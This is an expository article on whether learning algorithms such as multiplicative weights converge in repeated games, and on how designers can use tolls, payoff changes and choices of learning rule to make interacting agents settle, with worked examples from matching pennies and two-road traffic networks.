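# Designing games and learning rules so that interacting AI agents converge

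## Why learning agents may never settle, and where a designer can intervene

Companies increasingly leave repeated decisions to software agents that choose actions for an owner, observe the results and adapt. Such agents bid in display-advertising auctions and set prices on online platforms such as Amazon. Each agent's earnings depend on what the others do, and the others adapt partly in response to it, so what each agent is trying to learn changes as it learns. Economists and computer scientists study this under the name of learning in games. They ask whether the agents' behaviour settles and, if so, where. The answers matter to anyone who controls the rules, the payments or the software, because that person can often change whether the agents settle.

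### Games, equilibrium and regret

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is either pure, which means it picks one action for certain, or mixed, which means it gives each action a probability. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The theorem does not show that players who start with other strategies will reach an equilibrium.

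Whether learning agents settle depends on the learning rule, the procedure by which an agent changes its strategy after seeing results. One of the most studied rules is multiplicative weights. After each round, the agent multiplies the probability of every action by exp(h × payoff), where the payoff is what that action would have earned against the others' current strategies, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The step size h sets how far the agent moves in one update. Actions with higher payoffs gain probability at the expense of those with lower payoffs, but no action's probability reaches zero.

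Regret is the usual measure of how well such a rule performs. An agent's average regret over T rounds is the difference between what the best single action would have earned in total and what the agent did earn, divided by T. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks to zero (or below) as play continues, whatever the other players do. Multiplicative weights has this property if the step size shrinks suitably over time. With a fixed step size h, the usual bound on average regret levels off at an amount proportional to h instead of shrinking to zero, as *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) explains.

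### Matching pennies, round by round

Matching pennies is the smallest example of a game in which agents fail to settle. Two players each show heads or tails. The matching player earns 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatching player's payoffs are the reverse. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, because if either player favored one side, the other could exploit it.

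Let both players use multiplicative weights. It is easiest to follow them through their log-odds of heads, ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50% and positive for a lean towards heads. Write a for the matching player's log-odds and b for the mismatching player's. If the mismatching player shows heads with probability q, heads earns the matching player 2q−1 on average and tails earns 1−2q. The gap is 2(2q−1), which equals 2·tanh(b/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Multiplying probabilities by exponentials amounts to adding to log-odds, so in each round

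- a moves by 2h·tanh(b/2),
- b moves by −2h·tanh(a/2).

Start the matching player at 60% heads and the mismatching player at 50%, with h = 0.1.

| Updates so far | a | b | Matching player, heads | Mismatching player, heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.000 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.405 | −0.040 | 60.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 0.401 | −0.080 | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 0.393 | −0.120 | 59.7% | 47.0% |

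At first only the mismatching player moves, shifting towards tails because its opponent leans towards heads. That shift makes tails the better choice for the matching player as well, which slowly follows. Once the matching player drops below 50% heads, the mismatching player has a reason to turn back towards heads. The two players' strategies circle the equilibrium in this way, taking about 64 rounds per circuit, and each circuit is wider than the last. The matching player's peak rises from 60% heads to about 63.5% after one circuit, then to near 68% and near 73% after the next two.

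The agents drift away from the equilibrium because each update is a straight step along a curved ring around it, and so lands slightly outside the ring. Each ring is a set of points with equal F = ln cosh(a/2) + ln cosh(b/2), which is zero at the equilibrium and grows with distance from it. The updates point along the ring because the two players' changes to F cancel to first order, but F still rises every round. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by a factor of √(1+h²) each round, or about 0.5% here. A smaller h slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

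Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, and Cheung, independently, proved that this is not specific to matching pennies. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, multiplicative weights with a fixed step size h moves away from that equilibrium and towards the edge of the strategy space, where some action has almost no probability. Cheung also showed that, if the equilibrium is unique and h is small enough, at least two action probabilities forever keep falling below any given positive level and then recovering. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends the divergence result to agents that draw their actions at random and learn from the draws.

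Each player's average probability of heads approaches one half, even though play does not settle. Summing the matching player's updates over T rounds shows that the mismatching player's average is exactly ½ + (a_T − a_0)/(4hT), where a_0 and a_T are the matching player's log-odds of heads at the start and end. In this game the log-odds grow only about as fast as the square root of T, so the fraction shrinks toward zero. By round 10,000 each player swings between practically certain heads and practically certain tails, with log-odds beyond ±25, but both averages are within one percentage point of one half. After a million rounds they are within a tenth of a point. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves a similar result for another classic rule, online gradient descent, in two-by-two zero-sum games. With a fixed step size, average regret vanishes even though play moves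 away from equilibrium.

### What "converge" can mean

Someone who reads that a learning rule "converges to equilibrium" therefore needs to know what does the converging.

*Last-iterate convergence* means that the strategies in use approach a fixed point, ideally a Nash equilibrium. An operator who has to predict tomorrow's prices or traffic needs this kind of convergence. Multiplicative weights with a fixed step size does not converge this way in matching pennies.

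*Convergence of the time average* concerns the record of play, meaning the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. The set this record approaches depends on the kind of regret the agents avoid, as Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) set out in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*. The regret defined above is external regret, which compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by playing one fixed action throughout. If external regret vanishes for all agents, the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Internal regret is a more demanding measure that compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one particular action with another. If internal regret vanishes for all agents, the record approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria.

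Both sets are easiest to picture with an adviser who draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing its action. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the advice and always play one fixed action. The players don't need a real adviser, because they can coordinate through their shared history of play.

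In two-player zero-sum games, if both players have vanishing regret, their average strategies also approach Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recounts that the same holds for fictitious play, a rule from the early 1950s in which each player best-responds to the observed frequencies of its opponent's past actions. In other games, a coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Bichler and colleagues point to games in which every player could play a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do) in every round and still satisfy the definition.

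The weakest form of convergence is *staying within a known range*. If the pennies players adjusted continuously instead of in steps, they would follow what biologists call replicator dynamics, and F would stay constant. From the same start, both would cycle forever between 40% and 60% heads, and an operator could plan for that range even though they never settled. This guarantee fails with discrete steps, and *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends that result to almost all zero-sum games.

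### The limits of uncoupled learning

The problem extends beyond multiplicative weights to all uncoupled learning rules. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Competing firms normally face this restriction, since a seller can see a rival's price but not the rival's costs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

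The theorem's assumptions matter because later work avoids its conclusion by dropping them. It assumes that players adjust their strategies smoothly in continuous time, without randomness. The learning rule depends only on current strategies, so it has no memory. Convergence must also be robust, meaning that small disturbances near the equilibrium die out at an exponential rate. The theorem does not require players to be rational or to improve their payoffs.

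The proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players sit in a circle and each shows heads or tails. Each earns 1 if its choice differs from the next player's and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, all three choose heads or tails with equal probability. Suppose we slightly change what player 3 earns for one of its two ways of differing from player 1. Player 1's equilibrium probability of showing heads then shifts from one half to some nearby value y, because player 1's mix has to leave player 3 indifferent between its actions. Players 2 and 3 still mix half and half. An uncoupled rule for player 1 doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so it behaves the same way in both games. It has to stay still at (y, ½, ½) in the altered game, where that is the equilibrium, so it also stays still there in the original game. This holds for every y close to one half, so player 1 never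 directly corrects its own small deviations from equilibrium. By the same argument, neither do the other players.

The matrix that records how each player's speed responds to each player's deviation has only zeros on its diagonal. A matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero. Their real parts are the growth rates of small disturbances, which therefore also sum to zero and cannot all be negative. This means some disturbance fails to die out, which contradicts the assumption of robust convergence.

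The theorem does not extend to correlated equilibrium, since Hart and Mas-Colell and others had already found uncoupled rules that reach it. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly described a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which the learning process has to supply some coordination if the equilibrium concept contains none.

Memory and randomness partly overcome the obstacle. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can reach a pure Nash equilibrium in any game that has one. But these procedures work by searching, which can take very long. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in games with n players and two actions each, any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds exponential in n in the worst case, even to get within some fixed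 distance of equilibrium.

Another remedy is to give each agent an internal variable besides its strategy. Control theorists call such rules higher-order. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a running record of recent payoffs, estimates their trend, and responds to a forecast of the payoffs. In discrete time, it can make this forecast by adding the change since the previous round to the latest payoff. For the pennies players with h = 0.1, this change to the rule makes their distance from the centre shrink by about 0.5% a round when they are near it, instead of growing by about the same amount, so play spirals inwards.

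Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, proved that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability (and a mild regularity condition), some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. The same rule still works if the payoffs change a little. But the rule has to fit the game. They also constructed pairs of games where any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one can never learn that of the other. Their earlier paper, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), showed that some equilibria, such as the mixed one in a simple two-player coordination game, require a rule that is itself unstable, which they considered unsuitable as a model of learning. So the 2003 theorem doesn't mean that learning must cycle forever in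 every game, but a designer can't expect one uncoupled rule to work in all of them.

Other obstacles come from the shape of the set of equilibria and do not depend on what the players know. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that for some games no dynamics, coupled or not, converge to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, narrowed that result considerably. The proof relies on a degenerate game, one with numerical coincidences in its payoffs, and on a demanding definition of convergence. Convergent dynamics do exist for non-degenerate games. For example, the players can pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But finding the right direction is as hard as computing the equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do that for all games. Biggar and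 colleagues conjecture that the same difficulty affects every dynamic that always converges, and they have proved this for two families of such dynamics.

*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, November 2026) shows that a topological barrier to convergence can arise even in games that aren't degenerate. The paper studies local equilibria, points at which no player can improve its payoff to first order by a small move. In its example, a zero-sum game, each player picks three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is only quadratic. The local equilibria form a closed loop of six edges plus one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule can leave every equilibrium where it is and draw all other starting points steadily into this set. Such a rule would continuously shrink the solid box of possible choices onto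 a set containing a loop while holding the loop still, which is impossible for the same reason that a drumhead can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

The barrier covers gradient methods, including those with momentum, forecasts or changing step sizes, under natural conditions on their memory. It still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so it affects a whole region of games. It does not cover randomised or discontinuous rules, or rules that head for one selected equilibrium. The last exception is the useful one for a designer, who seldom needs agents to be able to reach every equilibrium and usually prefers to choose one.

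### How common the problem is

Worst cases might be rare, so researchers generate payoffs at random and count how often they occur. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, studied two-player games in which players take turns choosing the best reply to the other's last move. This process ends either in a pure equilibrium or in a cycle. Cycles become more common as the number of actions grows and as the players' interests become more opposed. With ten actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycle. In simulations of 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, the share of cycles also predicted fairly well how often six more realistic learning rules failed to converge.

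*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) gives exact results for large games. If the players' payoffs are independent, the expected number of cycles grows like half the logarithm of the number of actions, and the length of the longest cycle grows like the square root of the number of actions. If the players have identical payoffs, there are no cycles, only pure equilibria.

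Adding players can make convergence less or more likely, depending on the learning rule. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied agents that gradually adapt mixed strategies in games with many actions. As the number of players grows, the range of parameters in which learning settles shrinks to nothing, which led them to suggest that chaos may be the norm. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about a simpler rule, in which each player randomly either repeats its last action or switches to a best reply. Among three-player games that have a pure equilibrium and very many actions, this rule is certain to find an equilibrium in all but about 1.3%. With four players, the exceptions fall to about 0.002%. Two-player games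 almost never have the property behind this result when the number of actions is large.

The two findings are compatible. Johnston and colleagues count only games with a pure equilibrium, which roughly 37% of large random games lack. They show that play eventually reaches one, but they don't bound how long that takes. A game can also have a path to equilibrium that most gradual learners never find.

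Random games are a baseline, and real auctions and road networks are not drawn at random. Bichler and colleagues scored games from 0 to 1 by how close they come to having a potential function, a single number that tracks every player's incentive to switch strategies. No-regret learning rarely converged in random games that scored below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6. First-price and second-price auctions scored much higher than all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids. In their experiments, learning converged in the first-price and second-price auctions but not in the all-pay auctions. Whoever writes the auction rules therefore influences whether the bidders' software settles, even without intending to.

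### Where a designer can intervene

The impossibility theorems concern learning rules that must work in every game without outside help. A designer can relax either condition, and there are four places to do so.

A designer can change the payoffs through tolls, fees and subsidies, which can move a game into a class where simple learning rules settle, such as games with a potential function. The designer can also restrict the preferences that participants may have or express. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that when players know a game belongs to a special family, they know something about each other's payoffs, which is information that uncoupled players otherwise lack. The designer may also control the learning rule itself, through its step size, its memory, or a penalty that pulls strategies towards a reference point and damps the cycles. A third party can supply the missing coordination by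 advising the agents, paying them or acting for them. The available options depend on who the designer is. A platform that hosts other firms' agents can usually change fees but not code, while a company that trains all the agents itself can change nearly everything.

Even when agents converge, the outcome can be bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so under multiplicative weights with step size h, the log-odds of defection rise by at least h every round. With h = 0.1 and an even start, each player defects more than 99% of the time after 50 rounds. The strategies converge to the unique Nash equilibrium, where each player earns 1 instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated. Pricing agents can instead settle on a stable price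 well above the competitive one, which benefits their owners at their customers' expense.

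## Congestion tolls and payoffs that give a game a potential function

Designers who change payoffs usually aim for a potential game, in which players who keep improving their own payoffs cannot go round in circles.

### Why improvements have to stop

A game is an exact potential game if there is a function φ that assigns a number to each joint action such that, whenever one player alone changes its action, φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In symbols, u_i(a) − u_i(a′) = φ(a) − φ(a′) for every player i with payoff u_i and any two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in i's action.

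Suppose players switch actions one at a time, and only when they gain. Every switch raises φ, so no joint action can occur twice. There are finitely many joint actions, so the switching must end. It can end only where no player gains by switching alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know φ or each other's payoffs.

Matching pennies has no potential function. Suppose both coins show heads. The player who wants the coins to differ gains 2 by turning to tails, and the player who wants them to match then gains 2 by also turning to tails. Two more switches, worth 2 each, bring both coins back to heads. A potential function would have to rise by 8 over this cycle and still end at its starting value, which is impossible.

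The prisoner's dilemma has a potential function that equals 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. It is highest when both defect, which is also the outcome with the lowest total payoff. A potential function guarantees an equilibrium where the agents can stop, but the designer still has to make sure that equilibrium is a good outcome.

### A toll on a two-road network

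In a congestion game, each player picks resources, such as the roads along a route, and the payoff from each resource depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every such game has a potential function.

Suppose many drivers, each too small to affect traffic alone, choose between two roads. The first takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. The second always takes 1 hour. The first road is never slower, so everyone ends up on it and travels for 1 hour. This is a Wardrop equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for traffic, in which all routes in use take the same time and no unused route is faster.

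Average travel time is x·x + (1−x)·1 = x² − x + 1, which reaches its minimum of ¾ at x = ½. Selfish routing gives an average of 1, which is 4/3 of that minimum. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio is never higher than 4/3 on any network whose travel times rise linearly with traffic.

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay it imposes on others. Travel time on the first road rises one-for-one with its load x, and each added driver delays the x drivers already there, so the toll is x, or ½ at the efficient load. With a fixed toll of ½, time plus toll is x + ½ on the first road and 1 on the second. Drivers are indifferent between the roads at x = ½, and average travel time falls from 1 to ¾. Time plus toll is still 1 for every driver, so the whole saving of ¼ goes to the operator as revenue, and drivers gain nothing unless the operator returns the money.

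The game already has a potential without tolls. Because drivers minimize costs, it is convenient to flip the potential's sign so that their choices lower it. Adding up the travel time that each successive driver on a road would face gives x²/2 + (1−x), which is lowest at x = 1. If the toll on the first road always equals its current load, a driver there faces a total cost of 2x, and the potential becomes x² + (1−x), which is the average travel time. The fixed toll of ½ gives a different potential, but both are lowest at x = ½. Drivers therefore settle where total travel time is lowest under either toll.

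This reasoning assumes that drivers know how long each road takes. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, instead model drivers who learn only from their own trips and plan their experiments optimally. In their example, route A causes a delay of 1 with probability x, its share of traffic, and route B always causes a delay of ½. New drivers start out believing that A's chance of delay is about ¾. If they put a weight of less than ⅓ on the next trip relative to the current one, none of them ever tries A, so it stays empty and free of delay. As drivers become more patient, they experiment enough for A's share to approach ½. The average delay is ½ in both cases, so learning alone does not reduce it. The lowest possible average delay is 7/16, which occurs when a quarter of traffic takes A. A fixed toll of ¼ on A produces this split in the limit of patient drivers.

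The toll has no effect on impatient drivers, who avoid A anyway. It also requires the planner to know how steeply each road's delay rises and how much traffic each should carry. But Fudenberg and He show that when delays are linear and drivers are patient, a wrong fixed toll raises average travel time by at most twice the largest error in any route's toll.

### Paying players for their effect on others

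The same idea applies well beyond roads. Let W(a) be the players' total payoff at joint action a. Suppose the designer pays each player i the sum of everyone else's payoffs, minus some amount that does not depend on i's own action. Player i then earns W(a) minus that amount, so a switch by i alone changes its payoff by exactly the change in W. This is true of every player, so W is a potential function for the game.

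The amount subtracted does not affect incentives, but it determines who pays for the scheme. If the designer subtracts nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, it pays out 6 a round once both players cooperate. If it instead subtracts what the other player would have earned had i cooperated, cooperators receive no payment, and a defector pays a fine equal to the harm it does, which is 3 against a cooperator and 4 against another defector. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 5 − 3 = 2 instead of the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector earns 1 − 4 = −3 instead of 0, so both players cooperate and no money changes hands.

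Researchers who train teams of agents use the same method to assign rewards. In a version called wonderful-life utility, each agent's reward is the team's total minus what the total would have been without that agent. *Stochastic Learning in Potential Games* (Tatarenko, 2018) lists sensor coverage, network routing and the assignment of vehicles to targets among the applications of potential games. A company that owns all the agents can set these rewards in software, but a regulator dealing with independent firms would have to measure each firm's effect on the others and collect the fines.

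Aligned payoffs can still leave players at a poor equilibrium. Suppose two firms each earn 2 if both adopt standard B, 1 if both adopt standard A, and nothing if they differ. The firms always earn the same amount, so their shared payoff is a potential, and it is highest where total welfare is highest. But two firms on standard A will stay there, because neither gains by moving alone. Occasional random choices can help players leave such an equilibrium. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, discuss logit response, under which players usually choose their best reply but sometimes try something else. In a potential game, as these random choices become rarer, play concentrates on the joint actions with the highest potential. Tatarenko's algorithms for continuous actions also use randomness to keep agents from settling at local minima of the team's objective,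 though the agents may still settle at a point that is not the global maximum.

### Splitting a game into two parts

Most games have no exact potential, but every finite game has a part that does. Draw a point for each joint action, connect two points if they differ in one player's action, and label each connection with what that player gains by switching. In a potential game, the labels are differences in height, as on a hillside. In a harmonic game they circulate: at every point, the gains and losses from all possible switches add up to zero. A 2011 theorem by Candogan and others shows that the labels of any finite game split in exactly one way into a potential part and a harmonic part. (Payoffs can also contain a third part, which no player can affect by its own choice and which therefore has no influence on behaviour.)

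Matching pennies is purely harmonic. At each of its four joint actions, one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2, so the profitable switches form a cycle. If an operator can raise or lower each player's payoff at each outcome by at most s, the gain from any switch changes by at most 2s. All four gains around the cycle therefore remain positive when s is below 1, and breaking the cycle requires payments at least as large as the stakes of the game. With smaller payments, the mixed equilibrium moves a little, and players using multiplicative weights with a fixed step size still spiral away from it.

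Bichler and colleagues define their score, potentialness, as the size of the potential part divided by the combined sizes of the potential and harmonic parts. Matching pennies scores 0 and the prisoner's dilemma scores 1. Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different meeting places, scores 0.94 without being an exact potential game.

They generated a million random games for each combination of player count and action count, drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. As they added players or actions, the average score fell and the scores varied less. They then ran multiplicative weights for up to 2,000 rounds with a slowly shrinking step size, starting from equal probabilities. Play rarely converged in games scoring below 0.4 and usually converged in those scoring above 0.6.

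These runs included only games with a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who switches alone does worse, because the rule can converge only to such an equilibrium. Convergence is therefore less likely in an arbitrary random game. Games with similar scores also differed considerably in how often learning converged from random starting points, so the score predicts convergence better for a class of games than for a single game.

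An auction designer may find the split more useful than the score. First-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts, so switching between their payment rules does not change the circulating incentives. Bichler and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the rule that decides who wins. In an all-pay auction, when bidders did not know each other's valuations, the score rose, a pure equilibrium appeared and learning converged.

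### Games that nearly have a potential

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo proved that a game close to a potential game behaves, in some respects, almost like one. They measure the distance δ between two games as the largest difference in what any player gains from any switch, and they find the nearest potential game by convex optimisation, which computers can do reliably. If players take turns improving, they end up among joint actions where nobody can gain more than δ times the number of joint actions by switching. In fictitious play, the observed frequencies of actions approach a neighbourhood of the equilibria that shrinks as δ does, provided the game is close enough to a potential game and has finitely many equilibria.

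The first guarantee weakens quickly as games grow. Two players with ten actions each have 100 joint actions, so a distance of 0.01 allows a remaining gain of 1, the largest possible gain if payoffs run from 0 to 1.

Being close to a game in which players converge doesn't help unless that game has a potential function or nearly has one. Candogan and colleagues give a pair of two-player games that differ in only one payoff, which is slightly above zero in the first and slightly below zero in the second. Players who take turns switching to a better action reach an equilibrium in the first game but cycle forever in the second.

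More recent work calls a game an α-potential game if a player's gain from switching differs from the change in φ by at most α. Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* that every finite game qualifies if α is large enough, and that at the maximum of φ no player can gain more than 2α. The bound is informative only when α is small. For example, matching pennies qualifies with α = 2, so the bound is 4, but no player can ever gain more than 2 in that game.

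### When every driver reacts at once

The proof that improvements must stop assumes that players move one at a time. Learning agents usually update simultaneously, and then even an exact potential does not guarantee convergence.

Let N users choose between two identical roads, each with a cost equal to its load. A share x of users takes the first road, so the roads cost Nx and N(1−x). The efficient split is half and half, and it is also the equilibrium, so no toll is needed. Let all users follow multiplicative weights with step size h, and write z for the log-odds ln(x/(1−x)). Each round, z falls by h times the difference in cost, which is N(2x−1) = N·tanh(z/2). The update is therefore

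z → z − hN·tanh(z/2).

Near the even split, tanh(z/2) is approximately z/2, so each round multiplies z by about 1 − hN/2. Small deviations die out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires hN < 4. Iterating the update gives the following results.

| hN | Factor near the even split | Long-run traffic on the first road | Average cost relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | settles at 50% | 1 |
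| 3 | −0.5 | overshoots, then settles at 50% | 1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | alternates between 86% and 14% | 1.50 |
| 8 | −3 | alternates between 98% and 2% | 1.92 |

When hN = 5, most users crowd onto whichever road was empty the day before. If any one of them picked either road and stayed on it, its average cost would fall by a third.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that the potential never falls under simultaneous updates if the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how fast the players' incentives change as strategies change. For the two roads, L is N/2, so the condition is that hN is at most 2, which is exactly the range in which users never overshoot. If players update one at a time, the potential never falls at any step size.

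Steeper costs make the problem much worse. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) studied two identical roads whose cost is the load raised to a power p. The even split is stable when hN^p is below 2^(p+1)/p, which is again 4 for p = 1. Above this threshold, traffic swings between two states, and the average cost approaches 2^p times the optimum as the step size grows. For p = 4, that limit is 16 times the optimum, and doubling the traffic requires a step size 16 times smaller to stay stable. The standard bound on the inefficiency of equilibrium grows more slowly than p, but it applies only to traffic that has settled.

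Tolls also affect stability. In the earlier example, with one road that takes x hours and one that takes 1 hour, untolled drivers all move to the first road whatever their step size h, because it is never slower. With a toll, the equilibrium has drivers on both roads, and they can overshoot it. Near an even split, each update multiplies the log-odds by 1 − hs/4, where s is the rate at which the cost difference between the roads grows with x. Both the fixed toll of ½ and the toll that always equals the load lead to the same efficient traffic if it settles. The fixed toll gives s = 1 and stability for h below 8, while the toll that equals the load gives s = 2 and stability only for h below 4.

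When the roads differ, large steps can produce chaos instead of a regular alternation. The usual definition here is Li–Yorke chaos, in which uncountably many starting points lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) shows that two roads are enough to produce it, one with a cost proportional to its load and one with a fixed cost. Piliouras and colleagues also found chaos under projected gradient descent, so it isn't specific to multiplicative weights. According to the survey of earlier work in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), giving drivers different or adaptive learning rates doesn't reliably remove it. Rules that gradually discount old experience can avoid it under some conditions.

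Long-run averages can be predictable even when play is chaotic. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) uses ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in moving systems, to calculate average costs and regret in a two-road game. The average share of traffic on each road matches the equilibrium. Average total cost is generally higher than at equilibrium, because cost rises more and more steeply with traffic, so swings in traffic add more cost than they save. An operator could plan a budget from these averages but could not forecast tomorrow's traffic. In some cases, several long-run patterns coexist and the averages depend on where play started.

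The obvious remedy is to choose a suitable step size. For two identical linear roads, convergence near equilibrium is fastest when hN = 2. Piliouras and colleagues object that independent drivers cannot tune their step sizes this way, because they would need to know the total traffic and the shape of the cost function, and to coordinate on using that knowledge. This objection is strong for separately owned agents but weaker for a navigation company that writes the software for most cars on a road and can measure the traffic. The company would still need a margin for days with unusually high demand.

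### Small steps can take too long

Small steps stop agents from overshooting, but the agents may still take impractically long to reach equilibrium. Multiplicative weights is one of a family of rules called follow the regularised leader. These rules add up each action's past payoffs and choose the strategy that does best on the totals, minus a penalty that usually keeps the strategy from becoming too concentrated. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed two-player potential games, in which each player has m actions, where every common member of this family can need a number of rounds exponential in m log m to get close to equilibrium. Shrinking the step size over time does not remove the problem.

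Convergence can be slow because players compare actions by their total past payoffs. If one action has earned 1 a round for a thousand rounds while another earned nothing, and their payoffs then swap, the second action needs another thousand rounds to catch up. The constructed games force players through a long series of such reversals, each taking longer than the last. Fictitious play, which has no penalty, can be even slower, needing a number of rounds that is doubly exponential in n in games with n players and two actions each.

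These worst cases show that a potential function alone does not guarantee convergence within a useful time, but they do not show that ordinary road networks behave this way. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved an upper bound on convergence time for any no-regret rule if players take turns and move only when the improvement is large enough, but that bound is exponential in the required precision.

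A later paper, *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026), shows that in some settings agents may never converge. It constructs a smooth objective that never falls during learning, while the agents always remain at least a fixed distance from satisfying the conditions for a local optimum. The cause is again accumulated history. Some direction always offers an improvement, but old losses in that direction outweigh it. Step size doesn't explain the failure, because learning in this construction is continuous. The paper also proves that in every finite potential game, the continuous version of the rule with a squared-distance penalty does converge to a Nash equilibrium. Gradient descent, which responds to current payoffs instead of accumulated ones, avoids the earlier failure and has much better speed guarantees.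 A designer who controls the learning rule therefore has good reason to choose one that discounts or ignores old payoffs.

### Tolls that adapt while drivers learn

A fixed optimal toll requires the planner to know the efficient traffic in advance. An adaptive toll starts anywhere and moves towards the harm that drivers currently impose on one another. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, analysed the rule

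new toll = (1−β) × old toll + β × current marginal harm,

where β is the toll's step size. For road traffic, the operator needs only the current flow on each road and the rate at which its travel time rises with flow. It does not need to know how drivers learn. If tolls and traffic both stop changing, each driver's cost equals its marginal cost to society, and under standard conditions total travel time is then at its minimum.

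In the two-road example, suppose drivers settle fully after each change in the toll. When the toll on the first road is p, a share 1−p of drivers use it, so the marginal harm is also 1−p. Each update then multiplies the toll's distance from ½ by 1−2β. With β = 0.1, a toll that starts at 0 rises to 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on towards ½. With β = 1, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Everyone uses the first road when it has no toll, the operator responds to the congestion by raising the toll to 1, everyone leaves, and the operator removes the toll again.

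An operator could instead adjust the toll in whatever direction appears to reduce total travel time, but this method can get stuck. If the toll in the two-road example is well above 1, nobody uses the first road, and a slightly lower toll changes nothing, so there is no slope to follow. The harm-based rule still lowers the toll in this case, because the harm on an empty road is zero. Maheshwari and colleagues give a two-road network in which nearly all the resting points of the slope-following method are inefficient.

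Proving that tolls and learning drivers converge together is harder, because each changes the other's target. Maheshwari and colleagues address this by making the toll adjust more slowly than the drivers. Both step sizes shrink to zero, and so does the ratio of the toll's step to the drivers' step. If the drivers' step after k rounds is k^−0.6 and the toll's is k^−0.9, the toll's step is about an eighth of the drivers' after 1,000 rounds and less than a sixtieth after a million. The proof can then treat the toll as fixed while drivers learn, and treat drivers as at equilibrium while the toll changes. It assumes that drivers would converge under any fixed toll, which excludes the chaotic cases above. For road networks, the proof covers only starting points close enough to the optimum.

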